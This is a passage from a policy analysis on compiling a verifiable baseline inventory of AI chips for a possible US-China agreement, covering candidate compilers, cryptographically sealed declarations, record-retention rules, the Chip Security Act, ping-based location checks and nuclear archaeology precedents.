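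Inspectors usually don't check declarations that aren't tied to a limit. The closest precedent may be the plutonium guidelines that nine states, including China and the United States, adopted in 1997. Each agreed to publish its civilian plutonium stock every year, with no cap on the amount. China reported its stock for the end of 2016 and then stopped, which allowed it to withhold later figures without having to lie about them.

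Early declarations would therefore probably be most accurate for chips that companies bought openly, since the seller has a matching record and the company has little to hide. They would be least accurate for smuggled chips and secret state projects. An early count could make those owners commit to details, even though it would not make them honest. North Korea's claim that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, gave inspectors something specific to disprove. Similarly, if a company falsely declares that it bought 4,000 H100s from a named seller in 2024, inspectors could disprove the claim with the seller's invoices, if those survive.

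## Who could compile and hold the inventory

An inspector can use a seller's invoice to disprove a false declaration only if someone has access to both. At present, many companies and governments each hold part of the paperwork. Whoever brings it together needs to be credible as well as competent, because a government may reject an accurate list from people it distrusts.

### Eight candidates

The table compares eight possible compilers. The last two columns are rough judgments.

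| Compiler | What it can see | Whom it can compel | Who would trust it | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendors | Their own sales, often only to the first buyer | Customers, through sales contracts | Investors, some governments | Immediately |
| US Commerce Department | Licensed exports, few domestic sales | American firms and foreign buyers of American chips | The US and its allies | Months, with a new rule |
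| Other national regulators | Imports and data centres at home | Firms on their territory | Mainly their own governments | Months to years |
| Intelligence agencies | Large sites, some smuggling | Nobody | Their own governments | Probably under way |
| Independent researchers | Public records | Nobody | Anyone who accepts their methods | Already started |
| Non-profit register | Whatever makers and owners report | Nobody, without laws or deposits | Possibly all sides | About a year for a pilot |
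| US-Chinese exchange | Whatever each side declares | Each side's own firms | Each side, as far as it can check | When both leaders agree |
| International agency | Declarations and inspected sites | Member states, under a treaty | Most members | Years |

Vendors have the best records, but they also have a stake in what the inventory shows. Outsiders couldn't check Nvidia's statement that it had accounted for every chip at Megaspeed.

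Intelligence agencies can look for chips that nobody has reported. Scher and colleagues want them to start before any agreement takes effect, so that each government has its own estimate of the other's stock. But an agency can rarely publish its evidence without exposing an informant or revealing how well its satellites work. Its count can help a government judge another's inventory, but a rival would have to trust the count without seeing the evidence.

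Research groups such as Epoch AI publish their calculations, so sceptics in China or the United States can check them, but these groups can't require companies to hand over invoices. National regulators can, but only within their own jurisdictions. Taiwan's could question TSMC and the server makers, and South Korea's could question memory makers, but only Chinese officials could order Huawei to disclose its records. For regulators to compile a world inventory, several governments would need to agree on a single reporting form and date.

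### The Commerce Department and the 2024 reporting rule

The US Commerce Department comes closest to having both a wide view and legal powers. An export rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security took effect on 19 November 2026. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. They also need one for chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Shipments to qualifying American-owned companies in the five countries are exempt, but exporters must report them, so the Bureau gets a record of both licensed and exempt shipments.

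The Bureau's licence files cover only exports, so they leave out most of the chips in the United States, which has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power. A company in Texas, for example, needs no export licence to buy from Nvidia.

The Bureau's proposed rule of September 2024 would have filled part of that gap by requiring quarterly reports on clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, even from companies with no plans to train a leading model themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, asked the Bureau to go further and create a registry of the individual chips in these clusters (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*). Chip makers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, buyers would report resales, and data centres would report their chip models, quantities and total speed. Officials could then compare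 several accounts of the same chips.

Chaudhry kept the Bureau's threshold, however. Pike Cloud's site, with less than a fifth of the necessary computing power, would have been exempt.

The Bureau appears not to have finalized the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. It could try again, and American companies would have to comply. But the Bureau also decides which Chinese buyers to refuse. A reseller that reported honestly might give it evidence against itself, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the inventory was meant to find more chips to cut off.

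### A non-profit register

An international non-profit might seem more neutral. Under one proposal, the maker would register each chip when producing it, and both buyer and seller would confirm every later sale. The buyer's confirmation is essential because a seller could otherwise claim to have sold chips it kept. Cloud companies would report rentals, and owners would report lost, stolen or destroyed chips. Chips sold to low-risk owners, such as gamers, would leave the register, but the shop's order number would stay on file in case a chip later turned up in an AI data centre.

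A non-profit can't fine anyone, so it would need either legal backing or some financial leverage over owners. One option is a deposit of, say, 5 per cent of a chip's price, which the maker would pay and the registered owner would receive in five yearly instalments. On a $30,000 chip, the deposit would be $1,500, repaid at $300 a year. An unclaimed instalment would alert investigators to a missing chip, and they could start with the last registered owner.

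The deposit probably wouldn't stop much smuggling, since anyone who could earn an extra $1,500 by diverting a chip would give up the refund. It also wouldn't help build the baseline, because nobody has paid a deposit on existing chips. Those would have to enter the register another way, most likely from vendors' shipping lists, and each holder would then confirm or correct its entry.

A public register would let anyone look for errors, but it could also help attackers choose a building to target. The non-profit could instead show each government the entries for its own territory and give vetted researchers wider access. Even then, Chinese chip makers would take part only if their government allowed it.

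### From voluntary disclosures to an international agency

Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical scenario in which an international register grows out of smaller steps, but they don't recommend that scenario.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do | What other countries would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track AI hardware and make limited declarations about it | Begin talks; some might also share information |
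| 2 | Open secure channels, announce large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential yearly reports | Volunteer the number of their large data centres |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of verifying chip use | Make safety commitments and share research costs |
| 4 | Put the full agreement into effect | Join it |

Two later stages deal with making superintelligence safe and then building it.

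The yearly reports come closest to an early baseline. They would cover each country's most consequential AI systems, the hardware those systems run on, and the locations and capacities of the data centres. But a government could truthfully leave out boxed chips in a warehouse, because no AI system runs on them.

Under the full agreement, a new agency called the Coalition Technical Body would hold the registers. The United States and China would at first fund the agency and choose its head, and their vetoes would keep either country from using it against the other. The agency couldn't take an early count, because it wouldn't exist until the agreement did, but it could take over a list that someone else had started, provided the entries were detailed enough to check.

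### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage mentions data on chips.

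On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides of the dialogue to share methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, but did not mention exchanging figures on chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details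 about chip data. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held its planned November session.

Washington and Beijing therefore have a forum where they could discuss exchanging chip data, but no known agreement to do so. They have started with a channel, whereas in Scher and colleagues' scenario, limited declarations about hardware come before secure channels.

The new American export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the meeting, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two countries' new Board of Trade is not an obvious alternative forum. Its remit appears to leave out advanced semiconductors and AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The two leaders are due to meet again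 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How to seal a declaration

A state that won't reveal its figures might still agree to commit to them now and reveal them later. Glaser and Philippe (2017), in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, explored this idea because most states were reluctant to make baseline declarations of their warheads. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, then designed a scheme for North Korea, whose leaders might fear that others would use a list of its nuclear sites to choose targets. The state would write a complete declaration, publish a short code calculated from it, and reveal the contents site by site as talks progressed.

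The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, but changing one digit gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the code or find two texts with the same code.

Suppose Sudland seals the entry for Pike Cloud's site. The codes here are invented and shortened.

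1. On 1 January, inspectors give Sudland a random number that they have just generated.
2. Sudland writes down the chip counts (12,000 H100s, 6,000 H200s and 2,000 A100s), adds a long secret random number, and hashes the text. The result is an inner code, 5e17.
3. Sudland writes down the site's address and operator. It adds a second secret number, the inspectors' number and the inner code, then hashes everything together. The result is the site code, 9f3c.
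4. On 10 January, Sudland publishes 9f3c and keeps the rest secret.
5. Two years later, Sudland reveals the text from step 3. The inspectors hash it and get 9f3c. They now know where the site is, but not how many chips were there.
6. Just before an inspection, Sudland reveals the text from step 2. The inspectors hash it and get 5e17, which matches the inner code they already have.

If Sudland changed 12,000 H100s to 10,000 before revealing the counts, the inspectors would get a different code and know that the text had changed.

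The secret numbers stop rivals from guessing the contents. Without them, if each of the three counts lay between 0 and 20,000, a computer testing a billion combinations a second could try all 8 trillion or so in a little over two hours. A long random number makes such a search infeasible. The inspectors' number shows that Sudland sealed the entry between 1 and 10 January, because Sudland couldn't have known that number any earlier.

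A country with many sites still needs to publish only one code. It hashes the site codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code remains. To disclose the entry for one of 1,024 sites, it gives inspectors that site's text and ten intermediate codes. The inspectors can then recalculate the published code without learning anything about the other sites.

### What sealing proves

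Sealing strongly protects against later changes. To get around it, Sudland would have to prepare two declarations with the same code. With a sound 256-bit hash function, this would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 10 trillion years for a billion computers each making a billion attempts a second. The choice of function matters, because researchers have found two inputs with the same code for an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a hash function and that the two be combined in a way that stays secure if either one does.

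None of this ensures that the declared figures are true. If Norland has 10,000 chips but seals a declaration of 8,000, inspectors will still find the false figure when they eventually open it. Norland could also refuse to open the declaration.

To help check completeness, Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, roughly a mile apart. Each point has its own entry in the calculation, whether or not it has a site. If American officials suspect a location, they can name the point, and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. If it hadn't, inspectors would visit. The same method would work for data centres, but only after someone had reason to suspect the right place.

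Sealed declarations are harder to check for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. Under the North Korean plan, the state would agree not to move weapons between sites, so inspectors who arrived later could still count what it had declared. AI chips change hands and wear out within a few years. If Sudland sealed an entry in 2027 and opened it in 2031, many of the chips it listed would be gone. Inspectors would have to compare the entry with invoices and destruction certificates, so a sealed declaration loses much of its value unless companies keep those records.

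States could also seal a new declaration at regular intervals. Philippe and colleagues suggest including the previous declaration's code in each new one, which would commit the state to all its earlier declarations.

Another addition, zero-knowledge proofs, would let outsiders test part of a declaration while it was still sealed. These proofs show that hidden data meet a condition without revealing the data, and Perry and Zhukov (2025) combine them with sealed records in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. Sudland could use such a proof to show that its sealed site entries add up to a published national total. Its rivals could then compare that total with vendors' sales to the country.

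### Whether China would accept an American count

The United States and its allies could compile a large inventory without China's help, because they have authority over Nvidia, TSMC and the main foreign memory makers. It could cover most chips outside China and most of those China imported legally. They would know much less about smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which probably provide well over half of the computing power inside China.

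China would have good reasons to reject a one-sided inventory as a baseline. It would leave America's declaration unchecked, and Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. American officials could also choose the estimate of China's smuggled chips that suited them. Within Epoch AI's range, that choice could change China's opening figure by more than a million H100e.

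Political distrust makes acceptance even less likely. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Beijing also doesn't always confirm American accounts of what the two sides have agreed. After a summit in May 2026, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that Chinese statements confirmed neither claim.

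The Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent. In the first American-Soviet talks on limiting long-range missiles, which began in 1969, Soviet negotiators largely worked from American figures for Soviet forces because Moscow wouldn't supply its own. This worked partly because American satellites could count missile silos and Soviet officials knew the true numbers. China might similarly work from American figures for large data centres that satellites can see. It has less reason to do so for smuggled chips, since its own officials may not know how many there are.

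A one-sided inventory would therefore be more useful as a negotiating draft than as an agreed baseline. The United States could give China the entries for chips on Chinese territory and invite corrections. Even if China disputed some of them, the two sides would be arguing about particular batches of chips instead of a national total. China would presumably want to see the American entries in return. The two governments could publish sealed declarations on the same day and then take turns opening one site each, so that neither had to reveal much before the other did.

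## Requiring companies to keep chip records

Negotiators may need years to agree on who should compile an inventory, and companies may discard the invoices needed to check it before then. A government can reduce that risk now by ordering companies to keep their records. This is a smaller step than requiring a declaration because no company has to disclose its chips or even count them. In its simplest form, a retention rule only forbids companies from destroying records they already have.

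### How long companies must keep records today

The US Export Administration Regulations, which govern most AI chip exports, require companies to keep records of each export for five years. The five years restart if the company learns that someone has re-exported or diverted the goods. US customs rules also require companies to keep records for five years after goods enter the country. In March 2025 the US Treasury's sanctions office doubled its record-keeping period to ten years, but its rule covers only transactions subject to sanctions, and most chip sales are not.

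Taiwan's Business Entity Accounting Act requires companies to keep invoices for five years after they close the year's accounts, and ledgers for ten. Ledgers record payments but rarely identify the chips involved. The EU's dual-use regulation requires exporters of controlled goods to keep records for five years from the end of the calendar year, while the EU customs code requires only three. Traders in Singapore must keep the documents supporting each customs permit for five years.

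The table shows when companies may first destroy their records under the rules in force in 2025, assuming that nothing restarts or suspends the retention period.

| Records | Chips sold in 2022 | Chips sold in 2023 | Chips sold in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export and customs | During 2027 | During 2028 | During 2029 |
| US sanctions, where they apply | During 2032 | During 2033 | During 2034 |
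| Taiwan, invoices | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | Early 2030 |
| Taiwan, ledgers | Early 2033 | Early 2034 | Early 2035 |
| EU export controls | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| EU customs | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Singapore trade papers | During 2027 | During 2028 | During 2029 |

American exporters may therefore begin destroying their 2022 records in January 2027. H100s first shipped in late 2022, so exporters may begin destroying the oldest H100 records towards the end of 2027. The world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025, so chips sold by the end of 2024 still provided about a third of its computing power at the end of 2025, or nearly 7 million H100e.

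These are the earliest lawful dates, and many companies probably keep their files longer. Under American tax rules, a company that writes off the cost of its servers over several years also needs the purchase records until about three years after it disposes of the servers, so an honest American owner should still have an invoice for every server in use.

Once the US Bureau of Industry and Security asks a company for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission, including after the normal retention period ends. The Bureau could write to the main chip and server makers now and ask for records of their AI chip sales since 2022. However, the provision seems to apply to requests for particular records, so a company might challenge a request that broad.

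Existing rules have two larger gaps. The export rules don't require companies to keep the paperwork for sales within the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. The general export rules also don't require companies to record AI chips' serial numbers, although they do for firearms.

### What a retention rule would need

Most current rules require companies to keep records of a single sale, but an inspector needs to trace a chip through several sales. The table outlines a rule that would make this possible.

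| Part of the rule | Possible duty | What existing duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Chip designers, packaging plants, server makers, resellers, repairers, and owners of more than 16 H100e | Mainly exporters and importers |
| Fields | Model, quantity, serial numbers, buyer, delivery address, date and main user | Most fields for exports, but usually not serial numbers or users |
| Serial-number links | A build record that connects chip, board and server, with updates after repairs | Almost nothing |
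| Resale | Both parties keep a signed list of serial numbers and notify the chip's designer | Invoices, and some records of re-exports |
| Scrapping | The owner keeps a destruction certificate with serial numbers and notifies the designer | Tax records may show the disposal |
| Duration | Ten years after each transfer, or five years after scrapping if that is later | Usually five years |
| Bankruptcy | The company's files go to a custodian before it closes | Very little |
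| Copies | An encrypted copy in another place, with a published hash | Nothing |
| Access | Regulators under existing legal powers; foreign inspectors only under an agreement | Regulators' access |

Google and Amazon need a special provision because they don't buy their in-house chips the usual way. It would require them to keep the delivery records that trace each batch from the packaging plant to a data centre.

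Companies are less likely to have a record of the main user than of any other field, but this is changing. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November export rule requires a licence for foreign data centres that supply more than 12 million points of TPP to companies headquartered in China. That is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Nvidia reportedly now wants to see the customer lists of neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, before it allocates any chips to them. A retention rule would require companies to keep those lists after the chips arrive.

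The ten-year rule is based on a judgment about how long diplomacy might take. If talks on a limit began in 2032, a five-year rule would preserve sales records only from 2027 onwards, while a ten-year rule would reach back to 2022. Many of the oldest chips would have worn out by then, but inspectors would still need their records to tell scrapped chips from hidden ones.

The rules should have a separate clause for bankruptcy because a failed company has nobody left to take responsibility for its files. Suppose Delmar Servers closes in 2028. Its build record may be the only document that connects the server on invoice 20418 to eight particular H100s. An American bankruptcy trustee can ask the court for permission to discard old files, and the trustee for a small firm has little money to store them. Handing the files to a custodian, such as a national archive or an accounting firm, would cost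 creditors very little.

The published hash is the same kind of short code that seals a declaration. If companies published one each quarter, inspectors could later tell whether a company had altered its files. Companies could encrypt the custodian's copy with a key split into three parts, held by the company, the custodian and a court, with any two parts enough to open the copy. The custodian and the court could then open it even if the company no longer existed.

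A government could introduce these requirements in two stages. It could ban the destruction of existing records immediately, since companies need no new equipment or forms to comply. The duties to record serial numbers and report resales would take longer to set up, and they would help little with past sales unless the owner can still read the numbers off the boards.

### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law on locating exported chips, though not on preserving their history. The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) began as a House bill from Republican Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties, including John Moolenaar and Democrat Bill Foster. In July 2026, legislators moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces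 US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the measures needed to be added to the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law. But Congress had not yet released the combined text, and its wording could differ from earlier versions.

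The other two measures would limit what China can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Neither appears to create a record of existing chips.

The version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips. The term is broader than it sounds. It includes:

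- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds good enough to show that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could vary the method by region and company. It could not use the Act to require kill switches or physical changes to the hardware, or apply the Act to chips in the United States. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, among other conditions.

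The most important passage for a baseline is a short one on enforcement, which would allow Commerce to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each, and to make designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors supply the information. The record would be close to a register of exported chips, but Commerce would not have to create it. The text also covers only the current end user and sets no period for keeping old entries, so officials could overwrite the previous holder each time a chip changed hands.

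In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, argues that Congress should make the record mandatory because it could help verify a later treaty. Her post also describes how the committee version of March 2026 softened the bill as introduced. That version extended the deadline for the first mechanisms from 180 days to a year and let Commerce choose whether to require improved ones, which the original bill had obliged it to do. The March version would still have required companies to report any chip whose location they could not confirm, but Huizenga's June text softened the bill further by letting Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

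The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says the company's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

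In September Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the Trump administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill (Mills (2026), *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Nvidia has since become more accommodating. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for checking the location and identity of chips. At Scott's hearing three days later, Jensen Huang, its chief executive, acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 Nvidia had lobbied to strip the Gain AI Act, a measure similar to the AI Overwatch Act, from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who champions the newer act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against him and complained that it now claimed to be on his side.

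### Locating a chip and knowing its history

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most useful study of what the Act's methods could achieve. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the researchers compared five kinds of checks: in-person inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory management software and geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four standards.

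A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner without using another device nearby to impersonate the chip.

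The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This result comes from a model rather than a field trial, and it depends on the costs and detection rates the researchers considered plausible. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. He also says nobody can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

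At best, the ping method locates a chip to within about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle with that radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore. The method can therefore tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not Pike Cloud's halls from a warehouse across the road. It also can't identify who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

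Sales records can help trace a chip that is switched off, though they don't confirm its current location as a ping can. Suppose an inspector in 2030 is looking for the H100 with serial number 40718823. If the chip is running and replies to a ping from Sudland, the inspector knows its rough location that day. If the chip is switched off, a ping can't locate it, but Delmar's invoice, Pike Cloud's asset register and any resale notice could still identify its last recorded holder. These records would also show whether the chip belonged in the 2027 baseline, which its location in 2030 could not.

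The two approaches also cover different chips. The Act's security requirements would apply to chips that companies export or transfer abroad once the rules take effect. A retention rule could cover chips already sold, including those in American data centres and those that no longer work. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry. A registry that kept each chip's past entries would serve both purposes, but only for the chips it covered.

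Fleet Intelligence monitors far too few chips to do either job for the world's stock. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it monitors just over 100,000. That is about half a per cent of the number sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement for neoclouds will begin.

### Objections to keeping the records

Companies would complain first about the cost. Tracking chips physically is expensive, but keeping files on them is far cheaper. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies used to send employees to watch a production run and follow the sealed crates to their destination. With files, if each chip's history took up 10,000 characters, the histories of 20 million chips would fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

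The main expense is staff time, particularly at small resellers that don't scan serial numbers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rule was already time-consuming for honest customers, though he accepted its purpose. Exempting small resellers would save them money but open a gap in the part of the trade that smugglers use. It would be better to let them send their serial-number lists to the chip's designer and keep no other records.

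Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern, since invoices show prices, discounts and customers. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, answers a similar complaint about location data by noting that companies already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power consumption and temperature. That doesn't fully meet the objection, because a customer may trust Nvidia with information it wouldn't want a government to have. A retention rule protects secrecy better than a reporting rule, since the files normally stay with the company that made them. The copies could also leave out prices, which inspectors don't need to trace a chip.

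A thief who stole a complete database would learn where most of the world's AI chips were and who used them. Storing each company's files separately would limit what any one theft could reveal, and encryption would protect the custodians' copies. Separate storage would also make it easier for a dishonest company to deliberately lose its own files, so an outside custodian needs to keep a copy too.

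American rules apply only to chips with a link to the United States, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A shell company abroad may be legally required to keep export records for its Nvidia chips, but it can close before anyone asks for them. The rules don't apply at all to a Huawei chip made and sold within China. The Chinese government could order its companies to keep their records without showing them to anyone. That would be a much smaller commitment than making a declaration, but other governments couldn't check that the companies had obeyed until someone opened the files. Even without China, an American rule that covered domestic sales and in-house chips would preserve the record of first delivery for most of today's stock, because chips from Chinese makers were less than 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025.

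## What nuclear archaeology shows about late reconstruction

If companies don't keep their chip records, inspectors who arrive years later will have to work with whatever evidence is left. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since the early 1990s and use nuclear archaeology to address it, reconstructing past production of weapons material from physical traces and old operating records. Their work offers the best available evidence of how well a late count can work, although chips leave different traces from plutonium.

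### A record of neutrons in graphite

In *Nuclear Archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed that a state first hand over each reactor's history of fuel, power and coolant temperatures, which inspectors would compare with records of uranium mining, fuel purchases and electricity. But people who knew a plant well could invent a consistent false history, so Fetter looked for physical evidence that would be harder to fake.

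A plutonium-production reactor splits uranium atoms, which releases neutrons. Some neutrons split more atoms, some turn uranium-238 into plutonium, and a few end up in the permanent parts of the core. In most early production reactors, the largest of these parts is a stack of graphite blocks, which slows the neutrons down. Operators replace the fuel many times but leave the graphite in place, so the number of neutrons that have passed through it rises with the total amount of plutonium made.

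Even very pure graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron and titanium. Neutrons change the mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) in these elements at known rates. Fetter suggested measuring long-lived radioactive products such as calcium-41. American laboratories later developed a method based on the ratio between two isotopes of one element. This ratio started at its natural value, so analysts don't need to know how much of the element the graphite originally contained (Gesh 2004, *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Primer*).

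Boron is a simple example. In nature there is about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. Boron-10 readily absorbs slow neutrons and boron-11 hardly does, so the ratio falls as the reactor runs:

ratio now = natural ratio × e^(−σ × exposure)

Exposure is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Boron-10's tendency to absorb neutrons, σ, is about 3.8 × 10^-21 square centimetres for slow neutrons. If the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 has halved, from 0.25 to 0.125, the exposure is ln 2 ÷ σ, or about 1.8 × 10^20 neutrons per square centimetre. Boron works best for low exposures and titanium for higher ones.

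Gesh describes how analysts get from there to a total for the reactor:

1. A cutting machine enters the fuel channels and removes plugs of graphite about 1 centimetre wide and 2 centimetres long from known positions.
2. Chemists clean the plugs and measure the isotope ratios with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass.
3. Analysts model one fuel channel and the graphite around it on a computer, then use the model to convert each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of fuel.
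4. They fit a smooth three-dimensional map to these local results and add up the plutonium across the core.

At one spot in BEPO, a British experimental reactor, the isotope ratios implied that about 0.16 grams of plutonium had been made per centimetre of channel. A reactor that averaged this amount along 1,000 channels, each 6 metres long, would have made 96 kilograms.

### How accurate the method is

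Fetter expected an accuracy of about 10 per cent. The main full-scale test took place between 1995 and 1997 at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. The operator supplied the reactor's design and fuel history but withheld its plutonium figures from the analysts. *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002) reports that the analysts took 90 samples and estimated that the reactor had made 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. The estimate agreed with the operator's records to within 0.3 per cent.

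The match was probably partly luck. An estimate with a standard error of 5.2 per cent should come that close only about one time in twenty, although the stated error may have been too large. The analysts also had better information about the reactor than a hostile government might provide. For a generic production reactor about which inspectors knew very little, Wood and colleagues report a calculated error of about 7 per cent from 30 samples.

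The relative error shrinks when inspectors add up estimates for several reactors. Russia made its weapons plutonium in 13 graphite reactors. If each estimate had an independent error of 5 per cent, the error in the total would be about 1.4 per cent. In practice the estimates would share some errors, because the reactors have similar designs. Even so, the method could greatly improve on the published estimates of Russian production, which ranged from 125 to 150 tonnes when Wood and colleagues were writing.

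### Where it fails

The samples have to come from graphite that has been in the reactor from the start. Russian operators replaced the graphite sleeves that lined their fuel channels, so a sample from a newer sleeve would miss part of the reactor's history. Water also leaked into some cores and may have brought in fresh impurities with natural isotope ratios, which would make the exposure look too low. Inspectors can drill past the sleeves and avoid damaged areas. A dismantled core is a more serious problem, because analysts need to know where each sample sat to map the exposure.

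Other reactors use heavy water instead of graphite to slow neutrons. Inspectors could sample steel parts of the core to estimate total neutron exposure, but Fetter points out that the United States used its heavy-water reactors to make both plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. Inspectors couldn't tell from the total exposure how much of each was made. They could only check whether the declared amounts of both are consistent with it.

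Enriched uranium, the other main weapons material, comes from enrichment plants, which concentrate uranium-235 and leave behind depleted uranium, known as tails. Fetter calculated that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails would be 10 to 12 per cent higher after a plant made weapons-grade uranium than after it made ordinary reactor fuel. A state could hide the incriminating tails, but the United States would have had to hide 100,000 tons of them to conceal a tenth of its highly enriched uranium. A small programme would have far less to hide.

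Researchers are still looking for better methods. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) describes enriched uranium as the one main weapons material without an established forensic method. It tested PTFE (Teflon) as a possible record of radiation inside enrichment equipment. Precise heat measurements could detect the damage expected after a plant had made enough uranium for one weapon. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) explores using the radioactive waste left after plants extract plutonium from used fuel, which might help where the reactor core no longer exists.

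### How records and physical traces check each other

Graphite measurements give the total plutonium a reactor produced over its lifetime, but not when the reactor ran or where the plutonium went. Operating records can supply those details, and the measurements limit how far anyone can falsify them. If a state declares half the plutonium that the measurements imply, inspectors know something is wrong even if the records look genuine.

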